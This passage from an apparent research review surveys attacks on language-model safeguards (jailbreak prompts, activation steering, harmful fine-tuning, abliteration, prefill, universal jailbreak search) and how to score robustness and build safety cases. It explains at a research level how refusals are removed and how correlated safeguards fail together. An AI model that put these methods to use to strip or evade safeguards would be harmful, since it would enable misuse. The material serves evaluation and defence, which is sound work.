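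A prompt attack that combines several persuasion techniques succeeded on 77 percent of requests to the unsteered Llama 2 and on 88.75 percent with JSON steering. If steering and the prompt attack worked on unrelated sets of requests, together they should succeed on about

1 − (1 − 0.77) × (1 − 0.115) = 80 percent

The higher figure suggests that each attack makes the other more effective, but the two need not share a mechanism. The prompt attack revises its wording after each failure, so even a slight rise in the chance of success per attempt can add up over many attempts.

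The study also offers some evidence about how steering works. Steering changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues' account would predict. The compliance vector also moved 60.8 percent of harmful requests, and the JSON vector 58.2 percent, to the harmless side of a boundary between harmful and harmless activations. These percentages are less reliable than the finding about the first tokens, because the researchers drew the boundary in a two-dimensional map that distorts distances.

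Prompts and fine-tuning can also combine. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on harmful examples that included a jailbreak prompt, then tested the models with the same prompt. This generally did more damage than fine-tuning on the harmful examples alone. Prompts that worked better on the original models also produced stronger fine-tuning attacks. Murphy and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerabilities to prompts and to fine-tuning are connected, but caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that worked well without fine-tuning.

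This correlation is across attacks, not across models, so it doesn't show that a model which resists prompts also resists fine-tuning. Part of it may arise because both tests use the same prompt, and a prompt that already weakens refusal will probably still do so after fine-tuning. That can't explain the whole effect, because adding a jailbreak only after ordinary harmful fine-tuning had just part of the effect of jailbreak-tuning.

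Another of their results suggests that a prompt can strengthen a fine-tuning attack without being a jailbreak. When they added a harmless instruction about style to both the training examples and the test requests, GPT-4o's StrongREJECT score rose from about 0.35 to at least 0.7. The model may have learned to treat the instruction as a signal to comply. The effect was inconsistent in Llama and Qwen models, so it seems to depend on the model as well as the prompt.

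### Hidden and absent knowledge

If such different attacks succeed because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, a model that never learned the dangerous material should resist all of them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They filtered texts about hazardous biology out of the training data with a list of keywords, in some cases followed by a classifier. The stricter filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. For comparison, they applied circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training, to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

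The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, whereas earlier defenses typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore any of the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled the circuit breakers. Filtering also improved resistance to prompt attacks, doing better than circuit breakers against GCG but worse when the prompt contained 16 worked examples.

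Attacks on the activations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on a version of the exam that hides the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks made the models better at guessing. That is plausible, because choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original exam, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

So a single change, removing the knowledge, helped against prompts, fine-tuning and activation attacks. The quantization result fits this pattern, since quantization restored nothing in the comparison model that had never been trained on the Harry Potter novels. This is strong evidence that hidden knowledge is a shared cause of vulnerability to these attacks, at least when the danger comes from specialist facts. Filtering can help much less against requests that need no special knowledge, such as writing a defamatory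 article.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could read the answers in the passages. Circuit breakers prevented this by disrupting the model's processing of hazardous text. The two defenses together resisted more attacks than either alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the passages. Presumably, fine-tuning disabled the circuit breakers and the passages then supplied the missing facts.

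### Three ways to the same compliance

Two attacks can make a model equally harmful and still change it in different ways. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) altered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using supervised training to imitate harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the models' own harmful answers, and abliteration. All three methods brought the models close to the maximum on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

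Kabir and Tiganj then looked for differences. They tested the models' general ability and asked them to judge whether harmful requests violated safety rules. They also added an instruction to reflect on safety before answering and tried to repair the models by restoring the original refusal direction.

| Test | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen (71.3% before) | 9.1% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
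| Arithmetic, Llama (84.6% before) | 0.7% | 81.5% | 84.2% |
| Recognition of harm | mostly lost | kept | partly lost in Qwen, kept in Llama |
| Harmfulness after reflection, Qwen | 4.29 | 1.53 | moderate fall |
| Harmfulness after reflection, Llama | 4.78 | 2.56 | larger fall |
| Effect of restoring the refusal direction | none | partial repair | strong repair |

They conclude that abliteration deletes a specific feature, that reinforcement learning leaves most of the safety mechanisms in place but changes what the model does with them, and that supervised training damages the model throughout.

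The conclusion about supervised training is the least secure. The trained model solved only 0.7 percent of arithmetic problems, down from 84.6 percent, so it may fail to recognize harm because it can no longer do most tasks. Supervised training needn't be this destructive. Murphy and colleagues found that three of the four OpenAI models they checked scored about as well on the MMLU exam after jailbreak-tuning as before. A fairer comparison would stop the supervised training as soon as the model complied with harmful requests.

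The contrast between reinforcement learning and abliteration is more convincing, because both left general ability largely intact. Abliteration nearly eliminated the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. Reinforcement learning preserved much of that difference, yet the models complied just as readily. A model can therefore stop refusing without losing its refusal direction. This helps explain why defenses that hide or protect the direction can block abliteration but still fail against further training. We can't tell from these results whether models would rank differently under the three attacks, because only two models were tested and all the attacks succeeded almost completely.

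Protecting particular weights doesn't stop fine-tuning attacks either. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified the weights that matter most for safety, about 3 percent of the total. Removing them compromised the safeguards with little effect on general ability. But fine-tuning attacks still worked when the researchers restricted changes to those weights. Fine-tuning can apparently get around the safeguards by changing other parts of the model, so it works differently from removing the safety weights.

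Some weaknesses may be specific to fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) proposed that safeguards weaken faster when the original safety data resemble the data in later training. They built safeguards for Llama-2-7B from 5,000 examples that were either similar or dissimilar to Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless instructions, and then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca. The harmfulness rate was 44.67 percent with similar safety data and 39.67 percent with dissimilar data. Adding a defense during fine-tuning widened the gap to about ten points. But after fine-tuning on plainly harmful examples, the model with dissimilar safety data did slightly worse (69.67 percent against 67.00). If the effect is real for ordinary training, a model's resistance to fine-tuning depends partly on how closely the new data resemble its safety data,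 which wouldn't matter for a prompt attack on the original model.

### When one kind of robustness excludes another

When attacks succeed for different reasons, a developer can still build a separate defense against each. The problem would be harder if protecting a model against one attack necessarily exposed it to another. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that this can happen to image classifiers.

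A simplified version of their argument uses two equally common classes of pictures. Each picture has one strong feature, which is +1 in the first class and −1 in the second. It also has many weak features, which are noisy but average +η in the first class and −η in the second, where η is small. One attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is enough to reverse the weak features. Another can change a single feature by up to 2, which is enough to reverse the strong one. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the first attacker, and a classifier that averages enough weak features withstands the second.

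No classifier can withstand both. If the first attacker alters a picture from the first class, its strong feature is +1 and its weak features average −η. If the second attacker alters a picture from the second class, the result has exactly the same description. The classifier can't tell which class such a picture came from, so whatever it answers will be wrong for one of them. The same holds with the classes swapped, which gives

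error rate under small changes everywhere + error rate under one large change ≥ 100%

A classifier with an error rate of only 10 percent under one attack must therefore have an error rate of at least 90 percent under the other. Tramèr and Boneh also found a milder conflict in experiments on real images. Classifiers trained against several kinds of change resisted each kind less well than classifiers trained against that kind alone.

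No comparable proof appears to exist for language models, and this argument doesn't easily apply to them. It depends on two attackers producing the same input from originals that require different answers. Something similar could happen with prompts if an attacker disguised a harmful request so well that it matched a harmless one. Fine-tuning, steering and quantization change the model instead of the input, so the argument gives no reason to expect that resisting them must weaken resistance to prompts.

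Defending against one attack has occasionally made another easier, but experiments have not shown that this is unavoidable. Training a Qwen model only against prefills made one form of abliteration more successful, but the full INSEP defense avoided this. Adding a defense against abliteration to TAR also improved resistance to fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' deeper safety training helped against every attack in their table. So far, defenses for language models have more often reduced general ability or caused refusals of harmless requests than made another attack easier.

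## What a single robustness score hides, and how to build a better one

A model can resist one kind of attack well and another badly, so a single robustness score depends on how the evaluator combines the results. Two reasonable ways of combining them can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Five ways to combine results

Let a₁ to aₖ be a model's attack success rates on k surfaces, so that lower is better.

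| Rule | Formula | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (a₁ + … + aₖ) ÷ k | surfaces that rank models alike |
| Weighted mean | w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ, with weights adding up to 1 | attackers whose habits are known |
| Factor score | sum of λz ÷ (1 − λ²) over the surfaces | results that mostly reflect one trait |
| Worst case | largest of a₁ to aₖ | an attacker who can choose freely |
| Area under a curve | average of a(t) as effort t rises from 0 to T | attackers with different budgets |

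In the factor score, z is a result rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is that result's loading on the common factor.

How much a mean reveals about any one surface depends on the correlations. If the surfaces have equal variances and every pair correlates at r, each surface correlates with the mean at

√((1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k)

If a robustness score is the mean of scores on five surfaces with equal variance, and every two surfaces have correlation r, then the mean's correlation with each surface is 0.92 when r is 0.8 but only 0.53 when r is 0.1. When r is 0.1, the mean explains 28 percent of the variance on each surface. It would explain 20 percent even if the surfaces were uncorrelated, because each one makes up a fifth of the mean.

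A weighted mean of attack success rates can be meaningful even if the rates for different surfaces are uncorrelated. If the weights match how often real attackers use each surface, the mean is the share of all attacks that succeed. However, it is hard to find out how often attackers use each one.

A factor score takes its weights from the correlations instead. Suppose two prompt attacks each have a loading of 0.9 and steering has a loading of 0.3. Each prompt attack then gets 48 percent of the total weight and steering gets 3 percent. Steering gets so little because it ranks models differently from the prompt attacks, regardless of how much harm it can do. The method also needs one dominant factor, but in the large study of safety benchmarks described earlier, a single factor explained less than half of the variance.

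The worst-case score requires no assumption about correlation, but it often can't separate models. Hossain and colleagues also report an average over the malicious attacks, which separates some models better. For example, the post-trained Qwen3-4B and its base version differ by 0.08 in average StrongREJECT score but by only 0.04 in the worst case. They interpret the average as a guide to how much searching an attacker would have to do. That holds for an attacker who tries methods at random, but an attacker who has read their study would start with the method that worked best on most of the models.

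The highest measured success rate also rises with the number of attacks. If nine attacks each have a true success rate of 50 percent and the evaluator tests each on 100 separate requests, the highest measured rate will average about 57 percent through chance alone. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested with the same attacks.

### Averaging over effort

The area under a curve accounts for how long a safeguard lasts. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned eleven models on hazardous or general biology for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each test they calculated

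tamper resistance score = safety × capability

Safety is the share of questions the model gets wrong on WMDP-Bio, the hazardous biology exam, and capability is its average accuracy on three general exams. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the whole run. The published values are all well below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed presumably divided the area by the length of the run.

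The normalized area under a robustness curve distinguishes a model that fails at step 50 from one that lasts 400 steps, even if both are equally unsafe by step 500. It equals the average result against attackers whose budgets are spread evenly between zero and 500 steps, so choosing where to stop the run also determines how much each budget counts.

Multiplying safety by capability at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another. Suppose safety is 0.8 and capability 0.2 for the first half of a run, and the values then swap. The integral is 0.16, whereas multiplying the two averages would give 0.25.

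Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defense, scored highest at 0.358. A Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and a Llama with TAR scored lowest at 0.145. The 0.005 advantage of the Llama with latent adversarial training over the undefended Llama means little, because halving the number of examples per training step changed the undefended Llama's score by 0.022.

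A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would score about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, which is higher than TAR's score. TAR's average accuracy was about 8 percent on hazardous biology and 14 percent on the general exams, both below chance, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. Phi-3-Mini's first place is also hard to interpret, because a model that never learned much biology can score well without resisting tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini's synthetic training data may explain its result.

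### How the weights pick the winner

SEAM and TAR, the two fine-tuning defenses that Kuo and colleagues attacked by other means, show how much the weights matter. On the BeaverTails requests, SEAM's attack success rate was 6 percent under prefill and 73 percent under abliteration, while TAR's rates were 9 and 26 percent. If abliteration has weight w and prefill has the rest, the weighted means are

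SEAM: 6(1 − w) + 73w = 6 + 67w

TAR: 9(1 − w) + 26w = 9 + 17w

SEAM has the lower score only if abliteration's weight is below 6 percent (50w < 3). With equal weights, TAR scores much better, at 17.5 against SEAM's 39.5. The right weight depends on what the attacker can do. For a hosted model whose parameters are secret, a weight near zero is reasonable, and SEAM comes first. For a downloadable model, a weight as low as 6 percent would be hard to justify.

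The threshold also depends on the requests. It is 15 percent on AdvBench and 22 percent on HarmBench. (The study reports two rates for TAR under abliteration on HarmBench, 33 and 77 percent. The higher one would move the threshold to 52 percent.)

Unequal effort affects the comparison even more. The figures above compare one fixed prefill with the best of 96 versions of abliteration. Kuo and colleagues also measured the results when the attacker tries fewer versions, chosen at random.

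| Abliteration versions tried | SEAM | TAR | SEAM ranks first if abliteration's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | anything |
| 5 | 16% | 12% | below 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 15% | below 21% |
| 20 | 39% | 19% | below 13% |
| 96 | 73% | 26% | below 6% |

Prefill would look more dangerous if evaluators put similar effort into it, as it did in the test of 50 open models with 115 prefills. An evaluator can make surfaces more comparable by giving each the same budget of computing time or money.

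### What the public leaderboards measure

The best-known public comparisons test only what an attacker can do through the input. The MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues, published in October 2026, is narrower still. It allows one text message per attack and excludes longer conversations, agents that use tools, and changes to the weights. It has two summary measures:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

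relative score = share of unsafe answers under attack ÷ the same share for a reference model

The gap alone can favor a bad model. A model that goes from 2 to 20 percent unsafe answers has a gap of 18 points, while one that goes from 30 to 40 percent has a gap of 10. The relative score, which determines the model's grade, avoids this problem but depends on the reference model. A model is graded "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between half and one and a half times the reference model's. If the reference model gives unsafe answers 20 percent of the time, a model at 29 percent still counts as good.

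Averaging over attacks also hides large differences. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 15 percent for encoding tricks, direct attempts to override instructions, and small changes to the wording. One of the eight models that Maple and colleagues graded, Qwen2.5-7B, may also look worse than it should, because it was one of the three models they tuned their attacks against.

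Their automated judge needs improvement too. It marked as unsafe 37.9 percent of the answers that human raters had judged safe. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail about 38 percent of the time, but the measured average failure rate under attack was 18.65 percent. The human-rated answers must have been harder to judge than most of the benchmark's answers, and the judge's error rate on the whole benchmark is unknown.

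An earlier version of the benchmark reported an average gap of 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 now. Maple and colleagues warn against interpreting the smaller gap as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. In the earlier version, MLCommons found that all 39 models did worse under attack than on ordinary safety tests.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measure robustness by the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least 75 percent of the test requests in one domain. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks and another 500 designed by experts, then tested these on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol,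 and they estimate that finding one this way, if any exists, would cost over $14,000.

Money is a promising common unit because the cost of a fine-tuning run can also be measured in dollars. However, the dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker. An attacker who screens jailbreaks cheaply before testing them thoroughly would pay about $393 to jailbreak Gemini in a typical domain, while one who skips the screening would pay about $3,300. The ranking of the four models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

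A single figure per model hides differences between domains. Neither random search nor expert design produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, although its safeguards failed in the other four domains. Experts designed ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3. Yet on F5 Labs' security index, where higher is better, Grok 4.3 scored 70.28 and Grok 4.5 scored 45.20. A buyer who worries mainly about biological weapons could prefer Grok 4.5 despite its lower score.

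Even "prompt attacks" may be too broad a category. Cisco (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns. Their success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite.

### Counting one attack many times

Suppose a test suite has five similar prompt attacks that each succeed 60 percent of the time and one fine-tuning attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time. The mean success rate is 65 percent. If the developer then blocks the trick that the five prompt attacks share and their rates fall to 10 percent, the mean drops to 23 percent, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model still succeeds 90 percent of the time.

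Timm and colleagues correct for this kind of duplication when they estimate costs. Their formula for the effective number of attacks is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ over all pairs)

Here ρ is the overlap between two attacks, from 0 to 1, and the pairs include each attack with itself. For two jailbreaks, ρ is the share of techniques they have in common. Ten equally weighted jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 between every two count as about 1.8 separate ones.

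The formula also works with correlations between results. The five prompt attacks that Che and colleagues tried on versions of one Llama model correlated at 0.78 or more, so they count as at most 1.2 attacks (25 ÷ 20.6). Correlations are the better measure when available, because attacks with no techniques in common can still break the same models.

### Models that are safe because they are broken

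Leaving out usefulness can distort a robustness score in either direction. Two defenses that Hossain and colleagues tested, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut Llama models' scores on a general exam from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, yet the average harm score after tampering was still at least 0.70. Someone who saw only the harm scores might notice a small drop and conclude that the defenses had helped a little.

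A broken model can also be rated unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then answered harmful requests with single characters, and an automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. Their results also depended on the benchmark. A Llama model trained on arithmetic was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests from BeaverTails. They recommend always measuring how coherent the answers are.

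Brugere and colleagues likewise measure coherence, directness, refusals of harmless requests and general knowledge alongside harm. If such measures are multiplied into one score, a developer can make up for a low value on one with a high value on another. For example, a model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.5 gets the same score as one with a safety of 0.5 and a capability of 0.9. Setting a minimum for capability and a maximum for refusals of harmless requests, and checking both before any ranking, would prevent this.

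One good capability test may be enough for a quick check. When tampering reduced a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10 percent, Hossain and colleagues found a similar drop on each of four other tests in 79 to 89 percent of cases. But harm scores depend on how large a drop the evaluation allows. When the team let attacks lower the MMLU-Pro score by up to 20 percent instead of 10, harm scores rose further, especially for two small Qwen models.

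### Developers who train for the test

Developers have a reason to raise a published score in the easiest way, which may be to train the model to recognize the test's attacks. Maple and colleagues therefore keep their attacks secret and show the details only to authorized reviewers. However, their original requests come from a public practice set, which they plan to replace with a private one. The techniques of Timm and colleagues can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to memorize, but a model could still learn to recognize the individual techniques.

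Leaving whole surfaces, such as fine-tuning, out of a score creates a worse incentive. If a leaderboard tests only prompts, a developer of open-weight models can't improve their score by making the models harder to fine-tune, even if the leaderboard keeps its prompts secret.

### The case for one number

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes a good case for simple comparisons. If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try others, so governments need to know which models are weakest. A shared standard could become a condition for public contracts and help regulators decide where to spend limited testing budgets. FAR.AI also cautions that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure.

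Simple rankings also attract public attention, which puts pressure on developers. They make it harder to advertise only the good results, whereas a developer with ten published scores can quote the best one.

A short profile with one figure for each level of access keeps most of these benefits. A buyer of a hosted service needs only the figures that match what its users can do. A regulator can set a limit for each figure, so that excellent resistance to prompts can't make up for poor resistance to tampering. If one model is at least as good as another on every figure, it ranks at least as high under any weighted mean, so people have to decide which attacker matters more only when each model is better on some figures.

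The results of Kuo and colleagues on BeaverTails are enough for a simple profile.

| Access | Test | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | plain request | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Service that allows prefill | one fixed prefill | 20% | 6% | 9% |
| Downloaded weights | abliteration and prefill combined | 86% | 73% | 28% |

Both defenses beat the undefended model on every line, so they rank above it under any weighting. SEAM and TAR swap ranks on the last line, so a reader can see which kind of access changes their order. The separate lines also show two gaps in the testing that a mean would hide. The first line includes no jailbreaks, and the last includes no fine-tuning, which succeeded about half the time against TAR in a separate experiment in the same study.

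A full profile also needs a line for customers of a fine-tuning service. Each line should give the worst result from all the attacks possible with that access, within a stated budget, next to the model's capability and how often it refuses harmless requests. Because each level of access includes the attacks possible at lower levels, measured robustness should never improve as access increases. If it does, the evaluator has probably tested the higher level less thoroughly.

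Accidental damage should have its own score. A mean weighted by how often people make each change suits it better than a worst case, because people who quantize a model to save memory or fine-tune it on company documents aren't looking for the most harmful version.

### Choosing a small set of attacks

Running every known attack at every level of access would take a lot of compute, but evaluators can use correlations between attacks to find redundant ones. They should start with the strongest attack at each level and keep it even if a weaker one correlates closely with it. The weaker attack can't replace it when the goal is to measure how much a determined attacker could achieve.

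For the remaining attacks, the evaluator can repeatedly add whichever one best predicts those still left out. Suppose prompt attacks A and B correlate at 0.9. Pruning correlates at 0.7 with A and 0.6 with B. Harmful fine-tuning correlates at 0.2 with A and 0.3 with both B and pruning. Squaring the correlations shows that A alone predicts 81 percent of the variance in B, 49 percent in pruning and 4 percent in fine-tuning. The evaluator should add fine-tuning next because A predicts so little of it. Together, A and fine-tuning predict about 83 percent of the variance in B and 52 percent in pruning. If the evaluator wants to predict at least 80 percent for every omitted attack, they can leave out B but must include pruning.

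Evaluators must calculate the correlations from many unrelated models, using attacks that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. One model with a new kind of defense can change the correlations greatly, as the model defended only against abliteration did in the comparison by Kuo and colleagues. Developers could cause a similar change by defending only against the attacks they know are in the set. Evaluators should therefore run some of the omitted attacks on each new group of models and recalculate the correlations.

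## What a safety case can infer from one surface about another

A developer can't try every attack on a model before deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The environment matters because the same weights can be safe behind a chat window but unsafe when anyone can download them.

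### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method from other British industries to AI. The developer first describes the system and lists the outcomes that must not happen. The developer then states assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody will steal the weights, or that companies with fine-tuning access will obey the terms of service. After that, the developer estimates the risk from each part of the system, alone and in combination.

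"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" distinguishes four types of argument. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A control argument relies on outside measures, such as monitoring, to prevent one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model behaves well although it could do harm, and resistance to jailbreaks is part of this type. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible.

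Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a case for an imaginary hosted assistant with dangerous abilities. The main claim is that the expected harm stays below a threshold. Three further claims support it: the only serious risk comes from novices following one known route, the safeguards keep that risk low, and the safeguards will stay in place. For evidence, a red team (people paid to break the safeguards) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The delay enters the risk estimate through

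chance of success with safeguards after (r/Q + E) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

Here r is the number of answers the novice needs, Q is the number the novice can use per day, and E is the number of days spent evading the safeguards. Suppose the novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, so the project takes 20 days. If evasion takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 60, the safeguards stop nine in ten of those who would otherwise have persisted long enough.

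The example follows UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a five-step plan that starts with what the safeguards must achieve and ends with the argument that they achieve it.

Several parts of this case hold only for a hosted model and no longer hold once the developer publishes the weights. The developer promises to fix or restrict the assistant within a month of spotting a growing risk. In a simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after someone found a universal jailbreak, so a month was fast enough. The case also depends on the assumption that nobody outside the company is both able and motivated to remove the safeguards.

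### From prompts to the other surfaces

A developer who has tested only prompts might argue that a model which resists them will resist the rest. Suppose a group of reference models has an average attack success rate of 30 percent under prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 60 percent under steering, with a standard deviation of 20. The two rates correlate at 0.6. A new model scores 6 percent under prompts. The best linear prediction for steering is

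60 + 0.6 × (20 ÷ 15) × (6 − 30) = 41 percent

The standard deviation of the prediction error is 20 × √(1 − 0.6²), or 16 points, so the 95 percent range runs from about 9 to 72 percent. With a correlation of 0.9, it would still run from 14 to 48 percent. In either case, a developer can't use prompt results to show that steering succeeds less than 10 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the reference models. If its developer trained it specifically against jailbreaks, its prompt score may have fallen while its steering score did not change. The correlations are also mostly unknown.

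GPT-OSS-120B was much more resistant to jailbreak prompts than to fine-tuning. The 30 jailbreaks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt succeeded against it only 9.1 percent of the time on average. But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, had already used reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance to train a near-final version of the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests. On written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that also aimed to improve its biology, the model scored above the human expert baseline.

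### From fine-tuning to prompts

Resistance to weight changes is better evidence of resistance to prompts than the reverse. Anyone who can change the weights can also write prompts, so the best possible attack with access to the weights is at least as good as the best possible prompt. Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing buildings for several times their expected load.

However, evaluators run particular fine-tuning attacks rather than the best possible one, so they can only observe how often the bound holds. Among the 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, it held on 64 for the five ordinary prompt attacks and on 60 for UK AISI's secret one. If the 65 models were independent, one exception would be compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But they come from about nine training runs, and even nine independent runs without an exception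 would be compatible with a rate of up to 28 percent.

The original Llama model, which was not among the 65, is another exception. The best prompt attack raised its score on the biology exam by five points, and the best tampering attack raised it by one. Nobody had removed the model's knowledge, so fine-tuning had nothing to restore, but a prompt could presumably still improve how it answered.

A prompt can also supply facts that fine-tuning didn't, as it did for the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology texts.

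The bound also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found researchers often report their own defenses withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams attack, the best defenses last only several hundred steps. A developer who relies on a weak fine-tuning attack could therefore set the bound too low.

But the bound is usually too high to be useful, because every model that Hossain and colleagues tested failed badly under tampering. If fine-tuning raises a model's StrongREJECT score to 0.85, the developer learns only that prompts probably can't raise it above that. The model could still resist prompts very well or very badly.

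### When a fine-tuned model still can't do the harm

Fine-tuning gives a much more useful bound when evaluators measure what the model can do after it stops refusing. Wallace and colleagues did this to help OpenAI decide whether to release GPT-OSS. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a seven-figure computing budget but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, to research biology questions with a web browser and to solve hacking challenges.

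In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On professional-level hacking challenges, the gain was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals couldn't help there. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

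The strongest kind of inference from one surface to the others starts with fine-tuning. Jailbreaks and steering mostly remove refusals, so they shouldn't reveal much ability that the fine-tuned model lacks, and quantization rarely makes a model more capable.

Repeated sampling is a partial exception. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

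The bound also applies only to the training and tools that the evaluators tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets were small and their tools simple, and that restoring the biology documents filtered out of the original training data might have helped. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues considered its failure to bring out a skill weaker evidence of inability than a failure of supervised fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues found that supervised training on solved hacking challenges didn't help either, but they didn't report a similar check for biology.

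Inability arguments are also becoming unavailable for the most capable models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The developer of such a model has to show that the safeguards work.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards in the hope that an attack which gets past one will meet another. Suppose refusals fail against a share p of attacks, an output filter fails against a share q, and the two kinds of failure have correlation r. Then

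share of attacks that beat both = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

This is the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes, rearranged. The next table sets p and q at 5 percent.

| Correlation | Attacks that beat both | Share of attacks beating the refusals that also beat the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the failures of the refusals and the filter have a correlation of 0.5, a filter that stops 95 percent of all attacks stops fewer than half of those that get past the refusals. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 93 percent chance of getting past both safeguards at least once, compared with 22 percent if the failures were uncorrelated.

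The correlation in this formula is measured across attacks on one system. Most correlations in robustness research are measured across models and can't replace it, so the developer has to run the same attacks against both safeguards and count how many beat both. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.25 percent of attacks do, the developer needs to run about 1,200 attacks and find none that beat both.

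When two safeguards fail at different rates, one can be redundant even if their failures are only weakly correlated. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and that Astra refused 91.5 percent. If a filter missed 5 percent of the same requests, and its failures were independent of the model's, about 2 percent of requests would get past both safeguards with Sol and 0.4 percent with Astra. For Sol, the highest possible correlation between the two failures is 0.28. At that value, Sol would refuse none of the requests that the filter misses, so its refusals would add no protection beyond the filter's.

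*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI safety methods. It compares seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, and points out that combining methods with identical weaknesses would give no more protection than using one alone.

Safeguards can share a weakness when one depends on another. In the example safety case, the developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. A jailbreak that the classifiers don't flag could therefore also avoid the ban. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues allow for this by adding time to a red-team member's record only when the system would have banned that person.

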